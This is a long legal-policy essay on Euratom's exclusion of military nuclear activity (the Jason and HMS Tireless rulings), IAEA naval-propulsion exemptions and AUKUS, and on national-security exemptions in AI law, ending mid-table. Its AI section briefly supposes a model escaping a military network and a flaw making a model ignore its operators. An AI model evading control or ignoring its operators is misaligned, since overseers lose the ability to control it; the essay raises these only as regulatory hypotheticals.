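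These articles also protect only information in the research and patent system. If the treaty covered military reactors, the founders would have carefully protected defence secrets in patent applications but provided no similar protection for waste plans. That would be odd, which gives the Court's reading some support. Articles 24 to 27 show that the Court stated its third step too broadly, but they only slightly weaken its conclusion.

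### What is left of Article 84

The defence exemption from safeguards is a more serious difficulty for the Court's reading. If the treaty does not apply to any military activity, safeguards would never have applied to a warhead workshop, and the negotiators had no need to exempt it. Yet the exemption in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* has conditions, which suggest that defence material that does not meet them is still covered by the treaty.

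France may have wanted an express promise, even a redundant one, to show its parliament. This could explain why the exemption exists but not why it is so narrow, because a government looking for reassurance would have preferred an exemption for all defence material.

A better reply is that the same uranium can begin in a civil plant and end in a warhead, so a treaty limited to civil activity still needs a rule for when the uranium stops being civil. On this reading, Article 84 provides that rule, and the treaty stops covering the uranium when special processing begins.

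This reply gives the words "specially processed" a purpose, but it does not explain the rest of the sentence. A warhead in a military establishment is part of a military activity whether or not an operational plan covers it, yet the negotiators required a plan. That requirement has no effect on the Court's reading, but on a narrower reading it keeps uranium under safeguards if the armed forces hold it without a plan to use it.

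The wording of Article 84 therefore supports Geelhoed's position. The Court's conclusion is easier to defend as a judgment about what France would have signed in 1957 than as a reading of the text.

The ruling did close the gap that Article 84's safeguards exemption leaves between workshop and base, if a weapon part's whole journey from one to the other is a military activity.

Under Article 84 alone, judges would need to know where a particular batch of material was and what had happened to it. After the Jason ruling, they may only need to know whether the activity was military. This is much simpler for judges to decide and also favours governments much more, because a defence ministry can easily show that it runs a plant but would struggle to describe the processing inside without revealing secrets.

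### HMS Tireless at Gibraltar

The Jason judgment left some doubt about duties that posed no threat to military secrets. The Commission already had a case about such duties before the Court.

In May 2000 the British nuclear submarine HMS Tireless arrived at Gibraltar with a crack in its reactor's cooling pipework. According to Verdú Baeza, the submarine had released an unknown amount of contaminated water on the way and still had 24 cubic metres of it in the cooling circuit. The navy reclassified the port as suitable for nuclear repairs after the submarine had moored there.

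British rules for such repairs required a protection zone with a ten-kilometre radius. Most of the people within that distance lived in Spain, where the zone did not apply, and they had no emergency instructions. More than 200,000 people lived in the Spanish towns around the bay. Environmental groups from both sides of the border complained to the Commission.

The Commission relied on a 1989 directive about radiation emergencies. Article 5(3) required governments to tell people who might be affected by an emergency, in advance, the basic facts about radioactivity and its effects, how the authorities would warn, protect and help them, and what they should do. None of this would have required Britain to describe the submarine's reactor.

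In its first letters, Britain argued that the treaty did not cover military uses but that it had met the requirements anyway. It sent the Commission Gibraltar's public safety plan, called GIBPUBSAFE, and said residents could read it in the public library. Verdú Baeza looked for the plan in two Gibraltar libraries open to the public and found it in neither. By May 2002 Britain was relying only on the military exclusion. The Commission brought Case C-65/04 in February 2004, and France again supported Britain.

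Spain did not join the case, although it normally joins proceedings that affect Gibraltar. Its government had accepted the British view that there was no risk of contamination, and in December 2000 a Spanish coordinating body had rejected the Andalusian regional government's request to sue Britain. Verdú Baeza argues that Spain's absence narrowed the case, because nobody asked the Court what duties a government has to neighbouring countries when a radiation accident could cross the border.

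In his second opinion, delivered on 1 December 2005, Geelhoed looked for a way to distinguish Tireless from Jason. He first considered whether it mattered that the two cases involved different parts of the treaty. The Jason case rested on Article 37, and the emergency directive rested on Article 31, which lets the Council set health standards. He concluded that this made no difference, because the Court had placed military activities outside the whole treaty.

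The second possibility was that the two duties posed different risks to security. Detailed data on military waste might let an expert work out a reactor's design, which emergency advice could not do. Geelhoed observed that posting a copy of GIBPUBSAFE to residents who might be affected would have been enough. But a distinction based on risk makes sense only if the treaty applies and security can excuse a breach. The Court had rejected that approach, so Geelhoed advised it to dismiss the case, as Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to tell public about radiological emergency* (2005) reported.

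On 9 March 2006, the Court ruled in a short judgment that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy. The only relevant fact was that the source of the nuclear energy was military. A directive cannot reach further than the treaty article it is based on, so because Article 31 did not cover military activities, the emergency directive did not cover them either. Britain therefore had no duty under the directive to inform anyone in Gibraltar.

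The Tireless case shows how broadly a scope exclusion can apply. In the Jason ruling, the Court had justified the exclusion by the danger to essential defence interests, but the exclusion applied in Gibraltar without anyone having to show such a danger. Verdú Baeza even suggests that telling residents what to do in an emergency could strengthen a country's defences. Under a derogation, Britain would have had to explain why giving residents this information threatened its security, and it would almost certainly have lost.

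Nobody disputed that Jason and Tireless were military, so the Court did not have to decide where the boundary between civil and military activity lies or what happens when a plant serves both purposes. The Commission still applies safeguards to civil material in shared French plants. Jason suggests that military status can outlast military use. The navy had stopped using the reactor in 1996, but the waste from dismantling it remained outside the treaty.

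The exclusion also affects Article 34, which requires a government to consult the Commission before "particularly dangerous experiments" and to obtain its assent if they could affect other members' territory. A nuclear weapons test seems an obvious example. After the two rulings, a member could carry one out without asking the Commission, even if fallout might reach its neighbours. Other treaties might still prohibit the test.

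### What European law can still do

Despite the exclusion, the Commission still receives some information about military pollution. Under Articles 35 and 36 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, governments continuously monitor radioactivity in the air, water and soil and report the results. The Commission can inspect the monitoring stations. In the Tireless opinion, Geelhoed pointed out that the overall levels necessarily include radioactivity from military sources, and Verdú Baeza thinks this still holds after the judgment.

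A monitoring station downstream of a naval dockyard could therefore detect a leak, but only after it had happened, whereas Article 37 was meant to let the Commission examine a disposal plan in advance. The source might also be unclear from the station's readings if civil plants used the same river.

This is less than Bourgès-Maunoury offered in 1956. Outside checks on the water, air and soil around military plants remain, but the plants no longer have to meet the treaty's radiation standards.

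In both judgments the Court added that the Community might be able to protect people from military radiation under the EC Treaty, which has its own provisions on health and the environment. The EC Treaty was formerly the EEC Treaty and is now the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Nuclear Engineering International called the Court's remark a "chink of light" for the Commission, but noted that the Commission would need the Council's support.

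Verdú Baeza notes that the precedent the Court cited is of limited help. In that 1990 case, the Court held only that trade measures could take account of the need to protect health from radioactive contamination. In 1991 it ruled that the proper basis for protection against such contamination was Article 31 of the Euratom Treaty. A government could therefore object that the other treaty was the wrong basis for radiation rules. The Commission could answer that Article 31 takes priority only where it applies, and that the Court had said Article 31 did not apply to military sources.

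A government could also invoke the EC Treaty's defence exceptions against a new law on military radiation, but it would have to meet their conditions. A duty to publish emergency advice might survive, because it is hard to see which essential security interest it would harm. The result would be close to what Geelhoed had first proposed for Euratom.

When the Council updated the radiation standards in 2013, it instead based the directive on Article 31 of the Euratom Treaty and left out the European Union's general power over public health, as Rzotkiewicz (2021) notes in *Anna Södersten, Euratom at the Crossroads*, a review of Södersten's book on the treaty. A directive cannot go beyond its legal basis, so the newer standards do not cover military activities either.

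National law still applies to military sites. The warhead sites in the Marchiori case needed authorisations from the Environment Agency to dispose of their waste, even though the English courts held that the Euratom Treaty did not cover the sites. But a national regulator answers to its own government and courts, and people in neighbouring countries may have little influence over either.

The residents around the Bay of Gibraltar were in that position. Spain and Britain completed an exchange of letters on nuclear submarines on 8 March 2006, the day before the Tireless judgment. Verdú Baeza considers the agreement clearly inadequate because it left Britain free to repair nuclear submarines at Gibraltar and set no clear rules on what Britain had to tell nearby residents.

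## Whether a civilian custodian can work beside a military exemption

Since the Jason and Tireless rulings, Euratom has had strong powers over civil nuclear material and none over military activity. Whether that division is sensible depends on how much civil controls can achieve alone and whether governments would ever have accepted anything stricter. Two other designs from 1946 and one from the early 1970s provide some evidence.

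### What an exemption gains and costs

A government determined to have nuclear weapons will not join a body that forbids them, and the French National Assembly's 1956 debate is good evidence for this. If so, the custodian can oversee that state's power stations only if it exempts the weapons program. The exemption also leaves other member states bound by the rules. Inspectors in Germany or Belgium keep all their powers when France moves plutonium into warheads, and Euratom still safeguards most of France's separated plutonium by weight.

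Inspectors who check only civil material also do not need weapons secrets, so governments have less reason to keep them out. The IAEA's rules changed in this direction. Under its older agreements, inspectors checked that particular plants and materials did not "further any military purpose". The later model agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, INFCIRC/153, extended inspections to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities but narrowed their aim to stopping its diversion to nuclear explosives.

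Critics can answer that weight is a flattering measure, because the most dangerous material is in the warheads, which the Commission's inspectors never see.

Unequal treatment may also make inspected states less willing to accept inspection, as the West German government warned in 1956. There is little evidence of this in Euratom. No member has left over the French exemption, and Britain left because it was leaving the European Union. Inequality has done more harm to the worldwide system. India has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it calls discriminatory, and has built its own bombs.

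Two further objections are that defence plutonium in a shared plant can hide a loss of civil plutonium, and that exemptions tend to grow. Euratom's exemption first covered the specially processed material of Article 84 and now covers military activity as a whole.

Any military exemption hides some material and favours some state, however well lawyers draft it. Two other problems, plants that mix civilian and military work and the gradual growth of the exemption, depend more on the drafting, so another system might handle them better.

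### The international plans of 1946

On 15 November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada warned against spreading atomic know-how before the world had acceptable safeguards. According to the IAEA, the word "safeguards" dates from that year. The American government then had to work out what those safeguards would be.

Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, published the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, led the panel that drafted it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the reasoning. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made fissile material in dangerous quantities, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with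 small reactors.

The panel had considered leaving the dangerous plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but thought this would fail because an inspector at a national enrichment plant would have to work out what the government meant to do with the product. If only the Authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors could look for the plant itself without having to judge the government's intentions.

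Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments that no great power could veto and allowed the Authority to manage some activities without owning them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto or let a foreign authority run its mines and plants. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

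This supports the argument about membership, because the Soviet Union, whose participation mattered most, would not join. But it is an imperfect test, because Baruch's plan included a temporary military exemption for the American stockpile, and the United States and its allies would have had a large say in when it ended. The Soviet Union objected to that exemption as well as to the Authority. Relations between the two powers were also so bad that a much milder plan might have failed.

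In 1956 Monnet's committee asked for something similar to Baruch's plan, on a smaller scale and among friendlier governments. Baruch's plan never became a treaty, but the Six agreed on one after keeping part of the common ownership and dropping the rule of exclusively peaceful use.

### One American owner for reactors and bombs

President Harry Truman signed the US Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while the United Nations talks were still going on. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians, and made it the owner of the fissile material produced in the country, whether for research or for bombs. The AEC ran the production plants and built the weapons. The president decided each year how much material and how many bombs it should make, and he could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces.

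The US Atomic Energy Commission had access to both civil and military material, so nobody had to decide when uranium had become military and should leave its accounts. Lilienthal, its first chairman, soon found that the United States had hardly any bombs ready for use, which shocked Truman. An agency with access only to civil material could not have discovered this.

But the AEC also made weapons, and military secrecy spread to its civil work. The act restricted information about nuclear power as well as bombs, which ended most cooperation even with Britain, a wartime partner. The arrangement ended in stages. The armed forces took over most finished weapons during the 1950s, and in 1964 Congress allowed companies to own fissile material. Ten years later Congress abolished the AEC, mainly because the agency was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission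 took over regulating civil plants, and the weapons plants eventually went to the Department of Energy.

The United States also has a civil regulator alongside a military exemption, but the regulator oversees some military work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the private factories that make highly enriched fuel for the US Navy. Military secrecy does not have to keep civil inspectors out of a plant if the government is willing to give them security clearances.

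Euratom could hardly have copied the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both civilian and military nuclear programs under a president who could settle any dispute between them. Euratom's six founding states had no common government to do this, and a European AEC would have meant a European bomb, which France had ruled out in 1955.

### Safeguards and submarine reactors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons but not nuclear submarines. Mayhew (2023) explains in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* that the treaty requires inspections only of peaceful activities and bans only nuclear explosives, so neither rule covers a military reactor. A country can therefore take uranium out of safeguards for submarine fuel, even if the uranium is weapons-grade.

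Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets the terms, and it became Article 14 in many countries' agreements. As the IAEA text lays it down, a state that wants to withdraw material has to do the following:

1. It tells the IAEA about the activity and makes clear that this breaks no promise of peaceful use, and that the material will not go into weapons while it is outside safeguards.
2. It makes an arrangement with the IAEA that defines, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
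3. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
4. It puts the material back under safeguards as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree only to the arrangement's timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

France has far fewer duties under Euratom's rules, which require neither an arrangement nor reports on the material it has assigned to defence.

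The IAEA's Director General originally wanted its governing board to approve each arrangement. Mayhew's archival documents show that the committee drafting the model agreement resisted. Its members argued that the treaty allowed these military uses, so no government should be able to block another's submarines because it disliked them. They also wanted the IAEA to agree to each arrangement promptly.

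Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He expects the programmes in Australia, Brazil and South Korea to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside the IAEA's accounts, some of it enriched to 93 per cent or more. A thousand kilograms at 93 per cent contains 930 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about 37 bombs at the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms each. He also worries that each country that uses the exemption makes it easier for the next to do so.

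### The Australian arrangement in late 2026

Australia announced in September 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. It plans to have eight. According to Rauf, the first is due from the US Navy in the early 2030s. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023) puts delivery of the first one built in Australia in the early 2040s. In March 2023 Australia asked the IAEA to begin negotiating an Article 14 arrangement.

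The two sides had still not agreed on an arrangement by 10 September 2026, three and a half years later. That day Britain spoke for the three partners at the IAEA's board, in a statement published as the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). China had again put the submarines on the agenda. Britain accused it of political interference and rejected the suggestion that the partners would bypass the board, which is to receive the finished arrangement for "appropriate action". That could mean voting to approve the text or only taking note of it.

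By June, the talks had included how to draw the material balance area, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, Vienna, 2026). The IAEA had already visited sites in Australia and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. The partners maintain that the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared plants or hidden any nuclear activity.

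The design of the submarines should help, because their reactors will arrive as complete, welded units with enough fuel for the life of the vessel, so Australian workers will never need to handle the uranium. Australia has also told the IAEA that it does not intend to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. Without plants to do so, Australia would find it very hard to turn a reactor core into a weapon unnoticed. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse these commitments. He also finds little sign that the IAEA's members understand the technical details after more than four years of talks.

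Brazil and South Korea are following. Brazil wants to fuel its submarines with its own low-enriched uranium. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's mission welcomed Brazil's talks on "special procedures" with the IAEA and with ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina check nuclear material in both countries. South Korea formally asked for Article 14 talks in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). Edaily's *IAEA, 한국 핵잠 첫 보고서…"안전조치 협력 만족" 평가* (2026) reported that South Korea told the IAEA it would use low-enriched uranium.

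The Australian mission's list of statements, *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026), shows that the three programmes were listed separately on the board's agenda by November. The South Korean foreign ministry described the IAEA's first report on South Korea as favourable, according to Jung's *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026). Rauf recalls that South Korea once failed to report experiments in enrichment and plutonium separation.

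Paragraph 14 only partly supports the claim that exemptions grow. When Mayhew wrote in 2023, some fifty years after the paragraph was drafted, no country had concluded an arrangement under it. Now three governments want one, although the wording has not changed. In Australia's case, practice has become stricter than the text, because the partners have promised the board a role that the drafters refused it. They have reason to do so, since Australia needs the IAEA's agreement before it can take fuel out of safeguards, and it wants other governments to accept the result. France needs neither the IAEA's agreement nor other governments' acceptance to use its exemption under the Euratom Treaty.

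### What coexistence depends on

These cases suggest four conditions for a civilian custodian to do useful work beside a military exemption. Euratom meets one fairly well and the others only in part.

Inspectors must be able to see where the exemption begins. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, they would have looked for forbidden plants. In Australia, they could count welded reactors and check that nobody has opened them. Euratom inspectors can see the boundary at the exit of a purely civil plant, where the operator records a shipment to a non-safeguarded activity and they can check the weight. Elsewhere the boundary exists mostly in paperwork, since it depends on secret operational plans and France's own decisions to assign material. The Court's test of military activity is easier to apply, but it doesn't give inspectors anything to measure.

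Someone other than the exempt state also has to check that boundary. Euratom's inspectors are independent of France and have strong powers on the civil side, but France decides what to assign, and the Commission would need evidence of an infringement to challenge it in court. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if the agency is "not able to verify" that material under compulsory safeguards has stayed out of weapons. An Australian government that blocked too many checks would therefore risk being reported, at least over material that should still be under safeguards, whereas a French government that did the same would mainly make the Commission's case harder to prove.

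Plants that do both civil and defence work need their own rules, and this is where Euratom does best. French operators must declare the design of even these plants and account for the civil material in them. But the national-security exceptions are open-ended, and nobody has to tell the Commission the difference between the amount of defence plutonium that enters a shared line and the amount that leaves it. The American naval fuel factories suggest that a government can go further and admit civil inspectors with security clearance, though it is easier to trust inspectors from one's own country than from 26 others.

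Finally, the custodian needs rules for material that comes back. Paragraph 14 restores safeguards as soon as material returns to peaceful use, and inspectors can compare the returns with the running total that the state reports. Under Euratom's rules, such material is recorded when it arrives, but the amount does not have to match what left.

Matching withdrawals with returns is difficult for submarines because a reactor consumes its fuel. Suppose a navy takes out 930 kilograms of uranium-235 and returns spent fuel containing 500. The reactor should have consumed the other 430 kilograms, but only the submarine's operating records could confirm this, and navies keep those secret. A 6 per cent error in estimating this consumption could hide 25 kilograms, the IAEA's planning figure for a bomb, so a sealed reactor would give inspectors more assurance than good accounts.

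The accounting would be much easier for French warheads. Uranium and plutonium in a stored weapon decay so slowly that almost all of it remains after 40 years. Apart from material used in nuclear tests or lost in the workshops, all the material that left civil use for warheads should be in the arsenal, in a military store or back in a civil plant. France could choose to open such an account with the Commission, but outsiders could use the balance to estimate fairly well how many warheads France can build, and the French government decided in 2026 to stop disclosing even the number it has.

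## National-security exemptions in AI governance

The Court of Justice ruled only in 2005 that the Euratom Treaty does not cover military activity. Legislators wrote a similar exclusion into the text of the EU's AI Act. Other AI laws and bills treat military work differently, and one American bill would require companies to report on some of it confidentially.

An AI model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of data. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular task. Developers call the most capable models frontier models, and laws usually identify them by how many calculations their training took.

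### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for high-risk uses such as policing and hiring, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

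The EU AI Act's exemption for military, defence and national security uses is a scope exclusion, so a ministry that relies on it does not have to show that obeying the Act would harm security. The exemption applies "with or without modification", so it covers an ordinary commercial system that an army uses unchanged. It also covers private contractors, because it applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty is narrower, because ordinary uranium stays under safeguards until someone specially processes it for defence.

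The EU AI Act's exclusion grew during drafting. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes, and the final text added defence and national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) examined an intermediate draft from Slovenia's Council presidency and noted that the EU treaties refer to "military or defence" implications, which suggests that the two words have different meanings. The Act does not define "military", "defence" or "national security".

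Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives the legislators' reasons for the exemption. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy, as the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* shows. They also considered public international law a better framework for military AI.

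The recital then deals with systems that move between uses:

- If an army uses a system that a company sold for civil purposes, the military use is outside the Act.
- If a company sells a system for both civil and military purposes, the company must comply with the Act, but the army's use remains outside it.
- If someone uses a military system for civil, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies, and that user must make sure the system complies.

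The last rule identifies who is responsible when a military system enters civil use, a question the Euratom Treaty leaves open for dismantled warheads. A recital is not binding, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems, ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and simplify documentation for smaller companies. None of these changes concerns defence, and EU amendments do not normally change the original law's recitals, so the military exclusion is very probably unchanged.

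Article 2(3) does not specify who decides whether a purpose is exclusively military. A ministry or its supplier will decide first, and a regulator or court may disagree later. The hardest cases will probably involve national security, because it overlaps with public security, which the Act covers. A system that searches airport footage for terrorists could serve either an intelligence agency or the police.

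The Court of Justice has been less generous to governments in privacy law than in the Jason case. In October 2020 it ruled on British, French and Belgian laws that required telecommunications companies to keep customers' data or pass it to intelligence agencies. It held that a government cannot exempt a measure from EU law merely by stating that it protects national security. EU privacy rules still applied because the companies were handling the data. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this case law conflicts with the AI Act's exclusion, which covers companies as well as states. It predicts that other laws will limit the exclusion's effect and warns of further legal uncertainty.

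### The Council of Europe's two exemptions

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened a convention on AI for signature, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Its parties commit to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention treats defence and national security separately. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention's scope. This wording comes from the organisation's founding Statute of 1949, which keeps defence out of all the organisation's work. The negotiators therefore had little choice.

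Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The convention includes an understanding that any activities a party exempts will still be consistent with international law, including human-rights law, and will respect democratic institutions.

An intelligence agency that used AI to manipulate a domestic election would therefore act against the terms of its exemption. This is a weaker check than a derogation supervised by a court, because the convention has no court of its own. But critics can cite those terms as a standard, while the AI Act's exclusion and the Court's Euratom rulings provide none.

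### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which is a civil ministry, and would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it would rely on independent organisations to check companies' work.

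The public summaries of the first two bills do not mention defence or intelligence agencies. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists national security among the things the SAFE AI Act would protect. That does not settle whether the evaluators could test a model a company built for the Pentagon.

Schiff has addressed military use in another bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would set limits on weapons and surveillance systems that use AI, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. Legislators who pass a military law alongside a civil one do not have to choose between applying civil rules to an army and applying none.

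The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came from the Republican Jay Obernolte, and the Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text does not name any defence or intelligence agency, but several of its rules would affect such agencies.

The most important exemption is in the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk", which leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The definition otherwise covers a serious risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

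This phrase has at least two readings. Suppose the Defense Department lawfully runs a model on a military network and the model escapes. On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only harm that the department causes on purpose, such as a missile strike, so the escape still counts as a catastrophic risk. On a wide reading, it covers any danger that arises from the department's lawful work, including the escape. The bill's safety frameworks, independent assessments and emergency orders all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

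The bill treats secrecy more carefully. A developer must normally publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. If it supplies the model under a confidentiality obligation for security reasons, it can delay publication but must send the report to the Commerce Department by the time of release. A developer may also redact passages to protect national security, but it must explain the type of redaction and give the department the full text.

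Outside auditors would also see unredacted material. The developer could require them to read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies, much as Euratom leaves sensitive drawings under seal at the plant.

These rules work like a derogation, because the company must still report and national security affects only who receives the report. However, the rules bind only the company and do not give the Commerce Department a right to inspect the armed forces.

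The Trump administration already has its own system, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in practice requiring approval before models are released. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published its framework. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. Outsiders could not read even the civil rules of this system, whereas under Euratom the civil rules are public and military work is secret.

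### The exemptions compared

Neither recital 24 nor the Council of Europe's convention cites Euratom. The comparison is therefore based only on similarities in how the rules work, which do not show that AI legislators copied the nuclear treaty.

| | Euratom | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Special processing or military storage under Article 84; any military activity under the Court's rulings | Exclusively military, defence or national-security purpose | National defence, or protection of national-security interests | Risk from lawful federal activity; confidential supply for security reasons |
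| Who decides | France assigns material; the Court can rule on the treaty's scope | Nobody named; in practice the ministry or supplier first | Each party | The developer applies the rules; the Commerce Department and courts can disagree |
| Dual use | Civil material in a shared plant stays under safeguards | The supplier of a dual-use system must comply; the army's use is exempt | No specific rule | Emergency orders normally cover modified versions of a model |
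| Remaining duties | Records of material that leaves civil use; supplier countries' conditions | Duties for civil sales and civil uses | For national security, respect for international law and democratic institutions | Confidential reports and incident reports to the Commerce Department |

An inspector could in principle check whether material qualifies for Euratom's Article 84 exemption, because the exemption depends on what someone has done to the material. The AI Act's exemption depends on a system's purpose, which would have to be inferred from contracts, orders or how people use the system. In 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal panel warned against controls that relied on judging intentions.

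A purpose test is hard to avoid for AI because an army may use exactly the same model as a bank. Enriching uranium to 90 per cent, by contrast, changes it physically, and the product has few civil uses.

### A civil model in a defence ministry

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for European businesses with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. A European defence ministry wants a version that can analyse satellite images and suggest targets.

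Before the ministry gets involved, the company must meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Because training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes it poses a systemic risk, so the company must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The military exclusion refers to "AI systems" rather than general-purpose models, which supports the view that the company keeps these duties for its civil product even if an army also buys it.

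The company then copies the weights to the ministry's closed network. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can move in about 13 minutes. The civil version stays in place, so no record of the civil stock needs to change.

The ministry fine-tunes its copy on secret images, using 10²⁴ calculations, a third of one per cent of the number used in the original training. The targeting system is outside the AI Act because its use is exclusively military. The exemption would still apply if the ministry used the unchanged model for the same purpose.

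Even without the exclusion, the ministry would probably not become legally responsible for a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The threshold here would be 10²⁶ calculations, 100 times what the ministry used.

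The next difficulty is that military secrecy can keep a fault in a civilian model from being reported. This has no close nuclear counterpart, since a crack in a French warhead does not put the fuel in a Belgian reactor at risk. Suppose the ministry's testers discover that a certain type of request makes the model ignore its operators. The fault was in the original weights, so the bank's version has it too. The ministry may want to keep the discovery secret, perhaps because other countries' armed forces use the same model. The company cannot report a fault it does not know about, and even if it learns of the fault, secrecy rules may stop it from telling the civil regulator.

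Later the ministry lends the system to the police to look for smugglers. Under recital 24, the police must then make sure the system complies with the Act. The rule is clear, but the police may need technical information that the ministry has classified. If the ministry refuses to release it, the police cannot show compliance and should not use the system.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would produce a different result if the company and the ministry were American. The adapted model would count as a frontier model, because the bill adds fine-tuning compute to the original training compute, and the total is far above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The company could delay the public report on a confidential delivery to the Defense Department but would have to send a report to the Commerce Department.

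If Commerce later found that the original model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it could order the company to suspend the model. Unless the order specified otherwise, it would also cover versions that had been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. Peaceful-use obligations on uranium similarly extend to plutonium produced from it.

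The order would bind the company, its affiliates, and any "person" who knew of the order and acted together with them. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. The company might therefore have to stop maintaining the targeting system while the Defense Department kept using its copy.

A developer could try to limit military use by contract, as uranium suppliers do. Anthropic, an American AI company, told the Pentagon not to use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance* reports that the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk and that Anthropic asked a court to block the designation. Its competitor OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon.

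A country that puts conditions on the uranium it supplies is sovereign and can stop its exports. An AI company that wants to restrict how an army uses its products is subject to that army's government, and the army may be able to buy from a competitor. Contract terms are therefore a weaker control than peaceful-use obligations, at least between a company and its own government.

### Weights, chips and kilograms

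Euratom's accounts work because a secret shipment of plutonium should eventually leave a gap in the civil stock. Secretly transferring a copy of a model's weights leaves no such gap, because the company still has the original. An inspector could check that file every day without learning how many copies existed. Inspectors could look for traces of copying in network records, but the company would control those records. Recovering a stolen copy would not help much, since the thief might have made more.

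For the same reason, public ownership of model weights would have less effect than public ownership of plutonium. An international body that owned the weights could sue people who copied them, but it could not be sure of getting every copy back.

Governments can still try to control model weights through export rules. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. Such a rule can deter a company from sending weights abroad, but it does not provide a way to count the copies.

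AI chips are a closer parallel to nuclear material, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

| | Fissile material | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
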